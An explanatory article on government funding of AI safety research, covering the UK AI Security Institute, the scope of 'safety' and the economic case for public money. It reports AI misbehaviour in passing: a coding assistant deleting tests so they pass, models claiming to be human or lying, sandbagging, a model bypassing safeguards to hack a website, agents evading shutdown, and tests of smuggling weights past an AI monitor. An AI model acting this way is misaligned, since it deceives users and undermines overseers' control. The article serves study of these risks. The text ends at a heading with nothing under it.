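# Public funding for AI safety research: priorities, scope and openness of model weights

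## What governments pay for when they fund AI safety

Public funding for AI safety research is the money, staff, computing power and other help that governments give to work meant to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) less likely to cause serious harm. Such funding is recent. The United Kingdom announced a task force on the most capable AI models in 2023, and several other countries have since set up institutes, grant schemes or shared computing facilities. The harms range from ones that people already suffer, such as chatbot scams, to ones that depend on future systems, including human extinction. The way companies build AI systems explains much of what the research costs and why outsiders often struggle to do it.

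### Models, training and weights

Most of this research concerns foundation models, which are AI models trained on very broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. A large language model, the most familiar kind, can summarise a contract or draft a condolence letter, and a hospital could train it further on X-ray reports. A chess program, by contrast, only plays chess. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time.

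Such a model learns the rules it follows from examples instead of having programmers write them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of this process. The developer first gathers and cleans enormous amounts of text, images or other data. In pre-training, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples. With text, it usually learns to predict what comes next. Given the words "The capital of France is", an untrained model is as likely to produce "spoon" as "Paris". After each error, an algorithm slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the right word a little more probable. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for example by having people rate its answers and adjusting the numbers again to favour the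 answers they prefer. Finally, the developer builds a product around the model. ChatGPT, for example, adds a chat window, web access and filters to GPT-5. Safety researchers have to know whether they are testing the model or the product, since a filter may block something that the model itself would have written.

A model's weights are the adjustable numbers that, after training, hold what the model has learned. Together they form a very large computer file. Anyone with the file and adequate hardware can run the model, retrain it, or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Someone without the file can only send questions to a computer that the developer controls and read the answers. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared models to helpers. He said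 a company controls every interaction with some helpers, while others "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with."

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. An open-source model, in the strict sense, also comes with its code and enough information about its training data for others to study and rebuild it, though people often call open-weight models open source too. Bengio and colleagues note that Meta's Llama models are open-weight but not open source. Managed access is an option between closed models and public download, in which approved users work with a model under conditions and the weights stay unpublished.

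Safety researchers work on the alignment of these models, which means getting an AI system to act as its designers and users intend. Suppose a programmer tells a coding assistant to make a faulty program pass its tests, and the assistant deletes the tests. The assistant may well have been able to repair the program, but it did not do what the programmer intended. If it had attempted a repair that did not work, that would have been a failure of ability rather than alignment.

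An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as a set of chemistry exam questions. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research organisation known as the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, developed an evaluation called RealityTest to measure whether AI systems admit to being AI when people ask. Its researchers collected 3,152 questions from about 750 people in five languages, put them to 17 text models and six speech models in realistic settings, and classed each reply as an admission, an evasion or a claim to be human. AISI's *RealityTest* page reports that the text models' admission rates ranged from 8% to 92% when they were asked directly. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did (26–37% against 10–18%). A one-sentence instruction never to admit being AI lowered the rate to between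 3% and 27%, even for models that were otherwise forthcoming.

A score of this kind therefore describes a model under particular conditions. Bengio and colleagues warn that test results do not reliably predict performance in real use and that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Both problems make the research harder and are part of why it needs skilled people as well as machines.

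### Five forms of public support

The most direct way for a government to fund AI safety is to employ researchers itself. According to its *About* page, AISI has more than 100 technical staff, who test leading models before companies release them and do research on topics such as cyberattacks and human control of AI. RealityTest came out of this in-house work.

Grants pay outsiders for research they propose. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first round of the Alignment Project, an international fund that backed 60 of more than 800 applications. The recipients include economists at Yale and MIT studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check, and a Stanford team trying to make the outcome of training easier to predict. According to its *The Alignment Project* page, AISI has since closed applications and thinks a similar programme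 in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

A government can also supply computing power directly. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) has supported over 800 research projects since its pilot began in 2024, according to the National Science Foundation (NSF). The NSF is now setting up a centre to turn the pilot into a lasting service. Researchers get free supercomputer time, cloud computing and access to models, as Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* explains. The scheme is open to all kinds of AI research, not just safety.

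For prizes and challenge funds, the funder chooses the problem. A prize rewards whoever solves it, while a challenge fund pays in advance for promising attempts. AISI's *Grants* page describes a Challenge Fund for universities and non-profit organisations. Its set problems included protecting AI systems from people who try to get round their safeguards, and applicants had to propose research that would not otherwise take place. The fund differed little from an ordinary grant, since applicants still wrote proposals and could submit ideas outside its list.

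Lastly, a government may invest in companies or pay for a national model, one that the country builds for itself. In April 2026, the UK government's Sovereign AI unit chose Callosum, a start-up whose software makes different kinds of chip work together, for its first equity investment, according to the government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. The government's stated reasons were growth, jobs and national security. Such an investment could still serve safety if the state used its position to insist on testing, or gained a model whose inner workings researchers were free to study. Whether public money for AI counts as public money for AI safety therefore depends on what the recipient does with it.

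### What one project needs

A hypothetical university team of four wants to find out whether popular chatbots deceive their users. The team first has to separate deception from error. Bengio and colleagues define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal. By that definition, a chatbot is not deceiving its users if it gives the wrong date for a battle because of an error in its training data.

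MASK, an honesty test described in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), offers one way to separate honesty from accuracy. The tester first asks a question neutrally to establish what the model treats as true, then asks it again in a setting that pushes the model towards a different answer. If the second answer contradicts the first, the test counts it as a lie. *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems*, by the test's makers, reports that larger models are not necessarily more honest, and criticises developers' claims of greater truthfulness for confusing honesty with accuracy.

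The team might write a scenario in which the model sells travel insurance. The model is told that the policy excludes floods and that it should close the sale, and then a customer asks about floods. There is some reason to expect a dishonest answer. In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne tested eight leading models, and seven claimed to be human when the task rewarded the claim, without being told to.

Wording mattered so much in RealityTest that a single scenario would prove little. With 500 scenarios, 20 phrasings of each, eight models and five repeats, the team has 400,000 conversations to run and judge. Its first need is therefore salaries for people to write the scenarios, build the software, and read a sample of the conversations to check that the automatic verdicts are right. The Alignment Project is one fund that covers salaries, other research expenses and expert advice. According to AISI's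 *How to apply* page, it normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones. This may be harder for an independent researcher than for a university, which can usually cover a few wages for a month.

The conversations also use computing power. The team pays the developer for each use of a closed model, and the Alignment Project offers credits for this and for cloud computing. To test an open-weight model, the team has to rent or borrow chips and run the model itself.

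Funding does not guarantee the team the access it needs. An ordinary paid account lets the team see a model's answers, but not what happens inside the model as it produces a falsehood. Some research on alignment and on the inner workings of models requires the weights themselves, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out. The team could do that part of the study on an open-weight model and hope that the findings carry over to the closed models that most people use. Or it could ask a developer for more access than the public gets. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), which deals with outside tests for dangerous abilities, divides such a request into access to the model, information about the model, and time. Time matters because a team that gets a model for a week cannot run a study designed for three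 months. *After the Award* (2026) lists several access schemes for academics from OpenAI and Anthropic. But OpenAI concedes that independent researchers often have difficulty doing work that depends on frontier models and a lot of computing.

The team also needs permission to publish, which can depend on both the grant agreement and the developer's conditions of access. A developer may not want people to know that its chatbot lies to customers, so a sensible team would settle this before it starts. It would also have to decide how much to publish. AISI released the whole RealityTest dataset so that others could repeat the work and test new models. But published test questions can end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores, so the team might keep some of its scenarios private.

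A grant can pay for salaries and computing power, but researchers need the developer's consent to get deeper access to a closed model and to publish what that access reveals. A government is probably better placed to get this consent than a small academic team, since companies already let AISI examine models before release.

### Which risks, whose work, what to release

When governments fund AI safety research, they choose which risks to cover, even if they don't state the choice. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, child sexual abuse material, harm to users' mental health, unreliable AI agents, open-weight models and loss of human control. It describes the science of child safety as comparatively mature, with the main obstacle being to get common standards and safeguards into use. For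 loss of control, it still calls for evaluations that work when a model can recognise that it is being tested. New research money would presumably add more knowledge about loss of control than about child safety, though that does not make loss of control the more urgent harm.

Funders differ in what they count as AI safety. When the British government announced more money for it in October 2026, it spoke of cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Alignment Project has a narrower scope, which AISI's *Our priority research areas* page limits to two challenges: preventing AI systems from doing things that endanger collective security even when they try to, and designing systems that do not try. The project might well turn down the invented study as research on misleading sales talk, which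 belongs to consumer protection. The same team would have a much better chance if it asked whether models hide their conduct from the people who supervise them.

Funders also choose who does the work. Government staff can see models early and brief ministers in confidence. Outside researchers bring a wider range of ideas, and the Alignment Project's applicants came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Developers know their own models best and have the most computing power, but they have a commercial interest in the results.

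The programme must also decide what to release, which may include findings, test questions, software and weights. AISI publishes many of its testing tools, including a software package called Inspect. The deception team could face a harder choice if it retrained an open-weight model to lie, so that it could test detection methods on a model known to be deceptive. Other researchers would find that model useful, but fraudsters might too. The team could replace test questions it regretted publishing, but it could not recall weights that others had already downloaded, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues stress, and any later fix would reach only users who chose to install it.

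## Product safety and existential risk

In April 2023 the British government said it wanted "safe and reliable" foundation models, but it did not say what the models should be safe from. A funder has to know this because different kinds of safety research may compete for the same budget, and research that stops a chatbot from misquoting a refund policy may do nothing to keep a much more capable system under human control.

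### The announcements of April and June 2023

The UK government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in a press release of 24 April 2023, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. Most of the release was about growth. Ministers hoped the models would speed up diagnosis and give teachers more time to teach, and cited a prediction that AI would raise global GDP by 7% over a decade. They treated safety mainly as a way to persuade people to use the technology. The taskforce would work on it "both at a scientific and commercial level", to support trust in the models and "drive their adoption". Ministers also wanted "sovereign" national capabilities, and planned to spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services. They promised that Britain would set a standard for AI safety, but did not mention human extinction, weapons or AI that escapes control.

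Eight weeks later, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* now put safety research first, in preparation for an international summit later that year. Hogarth, the new chair, was a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. He described AI safety as a field that had lacked resources while AI's abilities advanced rapidly, and agreed to give up personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe. AI companies had promised the task force early or priority access to their models. The task force also kept its older aims, and Chloe Smith, then Technology Secretary, expected it to help "deliver growth". Nobody said which risks it would study.

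### Four things that "safety" can mean

Commercial safety means making AI products reliable, secure and trusted enough to sell and use. A bank that buys a chatbot, for example, wants it to quote the right interest rate and keep account details private. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause large-scale harm, such as through a biological attack. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot effectively stop or correct it. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently destroys humanity's prospects.

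These categories overlap because they sort risks in different ways. Misuse and loss of control are causes of harm, existential risk is a degree of harm, and commercial safety is a purpose that research can serve. An epidemic started with AI's help could kill millions of people and still leave humanity able to recover. Loss of control can also be fairly minor. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. This was a product failure and resembled a crime, but it did not threaten human survival. People who worry about extinction would still want to study it, because a more capable system might do the same with worse results.

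In the introduction to its 2023 summit, the UK government made misuse and loss of control the two main subjects, and pointed to other international bodies already working on AI's wider harms to society. By then it had partly explained what it meant by safety, which it had not done in the spring.

### The dispute on LessWrong

Critics on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed existential risk from AI, saw the task force mainly as an investment in building more powerful AI, and thought it would draw Britain into an international race. They found no hint in the April announcement that "safety" included human survival. Some saw it as safety-washing, the use of safety language to make something else look responsible. One critic expected much of the money to go into a British foundation model and wanted at least a promise to withhold its weights. On the Effective Altruism Forum,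 which shares readers with LessWrong, *The UK government has recently made some big investments in AI* was more tentative. It was unsure what the government meant by safety, but considered the money more likely to advance AI's capabilities because ministers had promised £900 million for computing at the same time.

Hauke Hillebrandt, who took the hopeful side, agreed that the announcement read like safety-washing. But he gave more weight to the choice of Hogarth, who had signed a petition to pause AI development and written an article calling for significant regulation. The hopeful side also saw a chance to influence ministers before they had decided how to spend the money. The prime minister had reportedly said that the task force would "be about safety", so supporters could quote him, praise the spending in newspapers and make it awkward for the government to spend the £100 million on anything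 else. They argued that little would be lost if the plan failed, since the sum was about half a per cent of what investors were putting into the leading AI companies that year.

The critics thought a chairman's fears were weak evidence of what a programme would do, since Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI, had voiced similar fears.

The critics were right about the wording of April 2023. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, later wrote in its newsletter *National Institutions for AI Safety* that the British body's purpose "has always been the same", namely to evaluate, discuss and mitigate AI risks. That claim is hard to reconcile with an announcement about productivity and public procurement.

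The critics' reading was less accurate as a forecast. In September 2023 ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. They said the name reflected its work on systems that might threaten public safety and global security (Parallel Parliament, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, 2023). The UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), a progress report by Hogarth, described a mission to "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". The taskforce's advisers included Paul Christiano, who had led work on the alignment of language models at OpenAI, and its partners included ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested whether models could copy themselves and adapt without human help.

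Even then, BusinessCloud reported, the task force was supposed to find new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthen Britain's own capabilities. It lost both jobs in November, when it became the AI Safety Institute. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would continue the research and testing, while its parent department kept the other work. Loss of control became one of four areas for testing, alongside dual-use capabilities (those that help attackers as well as honest users), effects on society, and the security of AI systems. By February 2026, total funding for the Alignment Project was £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute (2026), which runs the project.

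The hopeful side was therefore more accurate about what the research would become, though nobody reserved the money for existential risk alone. Support for national capability also continued under another budget heading. In October 2026, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the government gave an additional £120 million to AISI and an additional £140 million to its Sovereign AI unit, which invests in British companies. We can't tell from this sequence of events whether the forum's campaign had any influence. Hogarth's appointment and the approaching summit probably mattered more. One programme that turned out well from the hopeful side's point of view is also weak evidence against a general warning about judging programmes by who runs them.

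### Broad and narrow definitions

The government could have avoided some of the confusion by defining AI safety in April. When it did so in November 2023, it described AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including psychological, social and economic harms. That definition covers both making a chatbot more reliable and preventing a system from escaping human control.

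Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a similar definition, which they call the Safety Conception. Research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This still excludes some work, such as research on whether an AI system has any right to exercise power over people. They reject two narrower definitions that they find in use. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harms from future systems. The Engineering Conception limits the field to the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. That limit would exclude proposals to license powerful models and philosophical work on whether an intelligent machine would have reasons to seek power.

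One argument for considering product safety and existential risk together is that the same research often bears on both small and large harms. Language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason: both were in the text they learned from. A second, practical argument is that researchers can expect to prevent more harm if they rank projects by the harm each is likely to prevent than if they rule some out in advance. Experiments are also easier to run and check on systems that already exist.

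Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that, under their proposal, research on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it had more merit than the alternatives. They suspect it does not have more merit. They advise funders to be open to projects whose applicants don't mention catastrophic or existential risks.

The practical argument works only if someone can compare the merits of the two kinds of research. A funder can estimate how many people a biased hiring tool affects, but the value of research on controlling future AI depends on the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and experts disagree widely about that chance. A panel judging both in a single competition may well prefer whatever is easiest to measure. Even if a funder accepts the broad definition, it seems more sensible to set aside separate sums for present harms and future catastrophes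 while the estimates are so poor.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, also argue for a broad definition, but start from what researchers publish. They found 2,666 papers in two databases and 117 more by following citations, and kept 383 after screening. They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, as when a system misreads a blurred photograph. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as AI that resists correction, and included a few papers directly about existential risk.

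These proportions depend heavily on the review's method. The search included work on machine-learning robustness and ended on 1 November 2023. It excluded online forums and most papers without peer review, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. The review is good evidence that many researchers work on safety without any interest in extinction, but it is not evidence of how researchers divide their time now.

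*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on existential risk, noted that many of its principles had "concrete, present-day analogues in safety and ethics". How much work on existential risk overlaps with ordinary safety work depends on the problem.

### Five hard cases

Most research on false answers serves commercial safety, since a chatbot that invents a drug dose is a bad product. Giving the chatbot a medical reference to consult should make it more accurate, but people can still misuse an accurate model, and it may still act against instructions. Research on dishonesty has a wider use. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* includes work on probes to detect signs of deception inside a model. The institute wants them partly to catch sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test and so hides a dangerous ability.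 A hospital could also use a reliable probe of this kind.

Product safety and the prevention of existential risk overlap most in the problem of bypassed safeguards. The trick that gets a shop's chatbot to write obscene poems may also get it to explain how to make a weapon. AISI's AgentHarm test gives harmful tasks to AI agents, which are systems that carry out several steps on their own. Leading models complied surprisingly often even without a trick, and more often when given simple wordings that worked on many models. The two aims require different levels of protection. A safeguard that stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts would probably satisfy a shop, but it may not stop a terrorist who keeps trying.

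A hiring tool that marks down women's CVs does serious harm but has almost nothing to do with extinction. It is also a poor fit for commercial safety, because the employer buys the tool but the applicant is harmed. An employer who never hears about the good candidates it rejected has no reason to complain. Comparing the tool's scores for men and women helps with fairness and little else. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that some forms of discrimination depend on how a system reaches its decision, and that outsiders may not detect them from its answers alone. The same is true of deception, so methods for studying a model's inner workings could help with both.

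Help with biological weapons is a different problem because a more reliable model makes it worse. A model that faithfully does what its user intends will give an attacker accurate answers. Safeguards developed for ordinary products are useful here, but someone also has to measure how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do. Paying customers gain little from that measurement. In its 2023 plan for AISI, the government argued that only governments could run some of these tests, because they require very sensitive knowledge. AISI's published agenda omits the details of its work on dual-use science. The research would be worth having even if no such attack could end humanity.

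The last case is an agent that evades shutdown. A company that lets an agent order its stock wants an off switch that works, so developers have a commercial reason to fix simple failures. They have less reason to fix an agent that misbehaves only when nobody is watching, because the customer doesn't see the fault. AISI has built 50 tasks that test the abilities an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. In one evaluation, the system does a legitimate job while trying to smuggle out a model's weights without another AI noticing. Few buyers of AI products would pay for this research on loss of control. Scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that know more than their supervisors, also matters most for future AI. One proposal is to have two AI systems debate an answer in front of a human judge, which might someday help a doctor check an AI's diagnosis.

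### National security as a third aim

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government had defined AI security in 2023 as protecting AI systems from attack, but Kyle used the term to mean protecting the country from people who use AI to attack it or commit serious crimes. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. It announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

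A national security approach to AI safety includes risks from both sides of the older division between product safety and existential risk. It covers biological weapons, which commercial safety work mostly neglects, and fraud, which is not considered an existential risk. It leaves out problems with products such as hiring tools. Ministers can also use it to justify funding research on dangerous AI to voters who don't believe AI could cause human extinction, which may be a large part of its appeal.

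Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a statement published by the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name reflected priorities the team had always had. This was not quite true of bias. The founding document of 2023 listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects for testing, and early in 2024 the AI Safety Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead its work on societal impacts. Work on bias had since moved from the institute to Kyle's department. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the department was addressing it through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance, which checks that organisations adopt AI responsibly. He gave no figures, so the committee could not tell whether the move had reduced funding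 for work on bias.

Loss of control remained a concern for the AI Security Institute. Kyle warned in his statement that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. In May 2025 the institute's *UK AISI's Alignment Team* described research on AI systems that act harmfully on their own, outside human control. The team thought that no known technical remedy would remain reliable beyond artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The institute also continued to study some social questions. Its 2025 agenda included studies of how AI manipulates people and new work on risks from the wide use of AI, such as changes in the labour market.

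The headline of Meyer's (2025) Fortune article, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, therefore went too far. Other critics had narrower complaints. The AI Now Institute (2025), an American research group, objected to the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It saw a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, where weaknesses in the models could themselves endanger national security. UKAuthority quoted Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who thought the government was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". He had a point about bias, which can harm a great many people without being a security threat. An institute with "security" in its name will find it easier to leave such harms to other organisations.

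HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) revived the commercial argument of April 2023, justifying new money for AI security partly on the ground that it would give investors confidence and "help drive adoption". But the funding was now aimed at specific dangers. The same package included £165 million for protection against biological threats, and Professional Security reported £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents".

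### Whether existential risk distracts from present harms

Many critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. *Nature* took this view in a 2023 editorial: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line and replies to it. The objection can be that such talk diverts attention or that it diverts money, but there is good evidence only on the question of attention.

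In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants in one group each read five news headlines and short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. They ran the first study in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

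Headlines about extinction made people more inclined to think that AI could cause such a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. But they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, they raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause those harms by 0.18 points. In the third study, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and about equally serious if they occurred.

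One contrary result came from the second study, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses (p = 0.051), and the larger third study found no such effect. But the third study had no British participants, so it could not rule out a distraction effect in Britain.

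*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that concern about extinction displaces other worries. In a test of campaign messages with 1,063 people, messages about existential risk mobilised people least in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children mobilised them most. Extinction therefore looks like a poor opening theme for campaigners seeking public support for AI safety.

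None of this shows what happens to budgets. People can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about bias, but a department that spends £1 million on one cannot spend the same money on the other. Ministers and officials make that choice, and a few persuasive advisers could change their minds without any change in public opinion. Sanchez-Graells raised the objection about money in *What's the rush*, when the task force was new. He accepted that such investments could be worthwhile, but not at the expense of the regulators who had to deal with AI's harms and were already short of resources.

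Testing that objection would require tracking spending and staff across departments for several years and estimating what the government would have funded without the task force. The 2025 renaming is at least a clear case of the institute dropping a present harm from its work, but this happened because ministers put national security first, not because they had become more worried about extinction.

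## The case for public money, and how much

The companies that build frontier models are rich, they employ many of the people who understand those models best, and they lose customers when a model misbehaves. It is fair to ask why taxpayers should pay for research that the companies could fund themselves. The argument for public money runs as follows:

1. Knowledge about how to make AI safe benefits many people who do not pay for it.
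2. A company bears only part of the harm that its AI may cause.
3. Companies therefore spend less on safety research than would be best for everyone.
4. Public money can fill at least some of the gap.
5. A government can spend that money well enough for the benefits to exceed the cost.

The case for public money can fail even if AI is very dangerous, for instance if the government hires the wrong people or pays for work that a company was about to do anyway.

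### Why companies may spend too little

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and the supplier cannot easily stop anyone from using it. Published safety research is close to a public good. Suppose a company discovers a reliable way to tell when a model is hiding an ability. If it publishes the method, every other developer can use it for free, and people with no connection to the company are a little safer. The company gets only a small part of that benefit. It could keep the method secret to get ahead of its rivals, but then their models would stay as dangerous as before.

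*Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, a 2025 paper for the Computing Research Association by Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to basic AI research in general. They doubt that markets will support ideas that are hard to make money from. They are mostly academics who would gain from larger federal grants, but their reasoning holds regardless.

The second premise is that an AI developer bears only part of the harm it could cause. If its AI helps someone start an epidemic, the worst the developer can face is bankruptcy, and everyone else bears the rest of the damage. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how competition makes this worse. In its model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) divide their resources between speed and safety, and each puts a larger share into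 speed as more firms enter. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win.

Companies already want reliable products, but they have less reason to study faults that customers never see or dangers that fall on strangers. Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work, according to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. For research done by AI itself, the figure was 12%. Anthropic called these numbers conservative because it had classed as capability work anything that helped safety and capability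 equally. A share of 6% sounds low, but it does not prove underinvestment unless someone can say what the right share would be.

### Making companies pay

Even if companies spend too little on safety, a government could change their incentives instead of spending its own money. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) want developers and owners to be legally accountable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. They expect this liability to encourage investment in safety. It probably would for moderate harms, such as an agent wiping a hospital's records. But liability is a weaker incentive to prevent the most extreme harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and no court would exist to enforce liability after human extinction.

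Regulation can act before harm occurs. Bengio and colleagues would require frontier developers to produce safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay within set limits. Aviation and medical devices are already regulated this way. Developers would have to fund much of the research themselves. Regulators would still need their own staff and methods to judge the safety cases, so this plan reduces the need for public money without removing it.

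The rules may also never be adopted, but a legislature that won't regulate AI may still fund research. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for government regulation and a broader slowdown. President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

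A levy would combine the two approaches, because the companies would pay but would not choose the projects. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. The public-good argument shows why somebody has to organise collective funding for this research, but not that the money should come from general taxation.

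### Whether public money replaces private money

Crowding out occurs when public spending causes private spending to fall. If a government spends £10 million on research into detecting deception, and companies respond by cutting £4 million from their own work on it, the field gains £6 million. If they cut the full £10 million, the field gains nothing, and taxpayers have paid for research the companies would otherwise have funded.

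The amount of crowding out depends on whether public work substitutes for private work or adds to its value. A government laboratory that develops the same filter as a company is a substitute. A government test that exposes a dangerous fault may instead force the company to spend more on repairs. Taufer and colleagues argue that federal money complements industry's investments and helps to drive them. They cite Andrew Barto's research on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), which the US National Science Foundation supported. Reinforcement learning is now central to the leading AI systems. This example shows that public research can open up a field for companies, but not what happens when a government enters a field in which companies already work.

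More money can also fail to produce more research because there are too few researchers. Taufer and colleagues report that the share of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022. If a public institute hires someone who would otherwise have done the same safety work at a company, the hire adds no research. Larger grants may just raise salaries for a while. Scholarships and training would take longer to help, but they would increase the number of researchers.

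A less familiar danger is that companies use the money they save through public funding to develop AI faster. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. With few firms in the race, the extra resources can also make AGI less dangerous when it arrives, but with many firms they make it more dangerous. General computing subsidies could therefore do harm in a crowded market. Grants restricted to safety research are more likely to help, though a developer that gets its safety methods free can spend more on speed.

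Funders can best avoid paying for research that would happen anyway by choosing work that companies have little reason to do. That means research whose results competitors can use, or tests whose results might embarrass a developer. Funders can also ask applicants to show that the research would not happen without the grant, as AISI's Challenge Fund did, but these claims are difficult to check.

### Whether governments are able to spend it well

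A government can identify a real gap in research and still fill it badly. Frontier AI changes within months, while civil service recruitment and procurement are slow. Bengio and colleagues, who favour much more government action, say it is unclear whether governments can quickly build the expertise to evaluate AI's abilities and its risks to society. They think national institutions will need far more money and talent than almost any current plan provides. Taufer and colleagues warn against buying chips only once, because that would leave plentiful but obsolete equipment.

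Some kinds of funding require less foresight from officials. Bengio and colleagues suggest prizes and advance market commitments alongside ordinary grants. In an advance market commitment, a government promises to buy a product if someone succeeds in making it. With either, officials do not have to guess which team or approach will work, and they pay nothing for failure. They must still define success, which is manageable for a vaccine but very hard for "a method that keeps a superhuman system honest", because a prize committee could not test the method on the systems it is meant for.

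AISI shows that a government can assemble a capable organisation, which is some evidence against the strongest pessimism. It is harder to say whether the organisation's work is worth its cost.

### Independence from developers

Even if companies spent the right amount on safety, there would be a reason for public funding, because they would still choose the questions, run the tests and decide what to publish. A company that finds a serious fault shortly before a launch has a strong financial motive to interpret the evidence favorably. Outsiders cannot correct for this if all the evidence comes from the company.

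According to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, even the 6% figure relies on Anthropic's best-effort labels for one week of its own computing. Anthropic has been more open than it had to be, and in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* it promises to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. But an evaluator who depends on the company's invitation, and perhaps on its fees, has something to lose by being harsh. Taufer and colleagues add that large technology companies have little incentive to provide resources to people who might compete with them, and independent testing often requires those resources.

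Publicly funded researchers depend on ministers instead of developers. A government that wants data centres, or that owns shares in AI companies, has its own reasons to prefer favourable findings. Researchers on fixed-term grants from a research council are less exposed to this pressure than those at an institute inside a ministry, though they usually have less access to unreleased models.

The public-good argument favours funding discoveries that anyone can use. The need for independence also justifies funding outside researchers to repeat tests that a company has already run, because their results don't rely on the company's own testing.

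### A third of research spending

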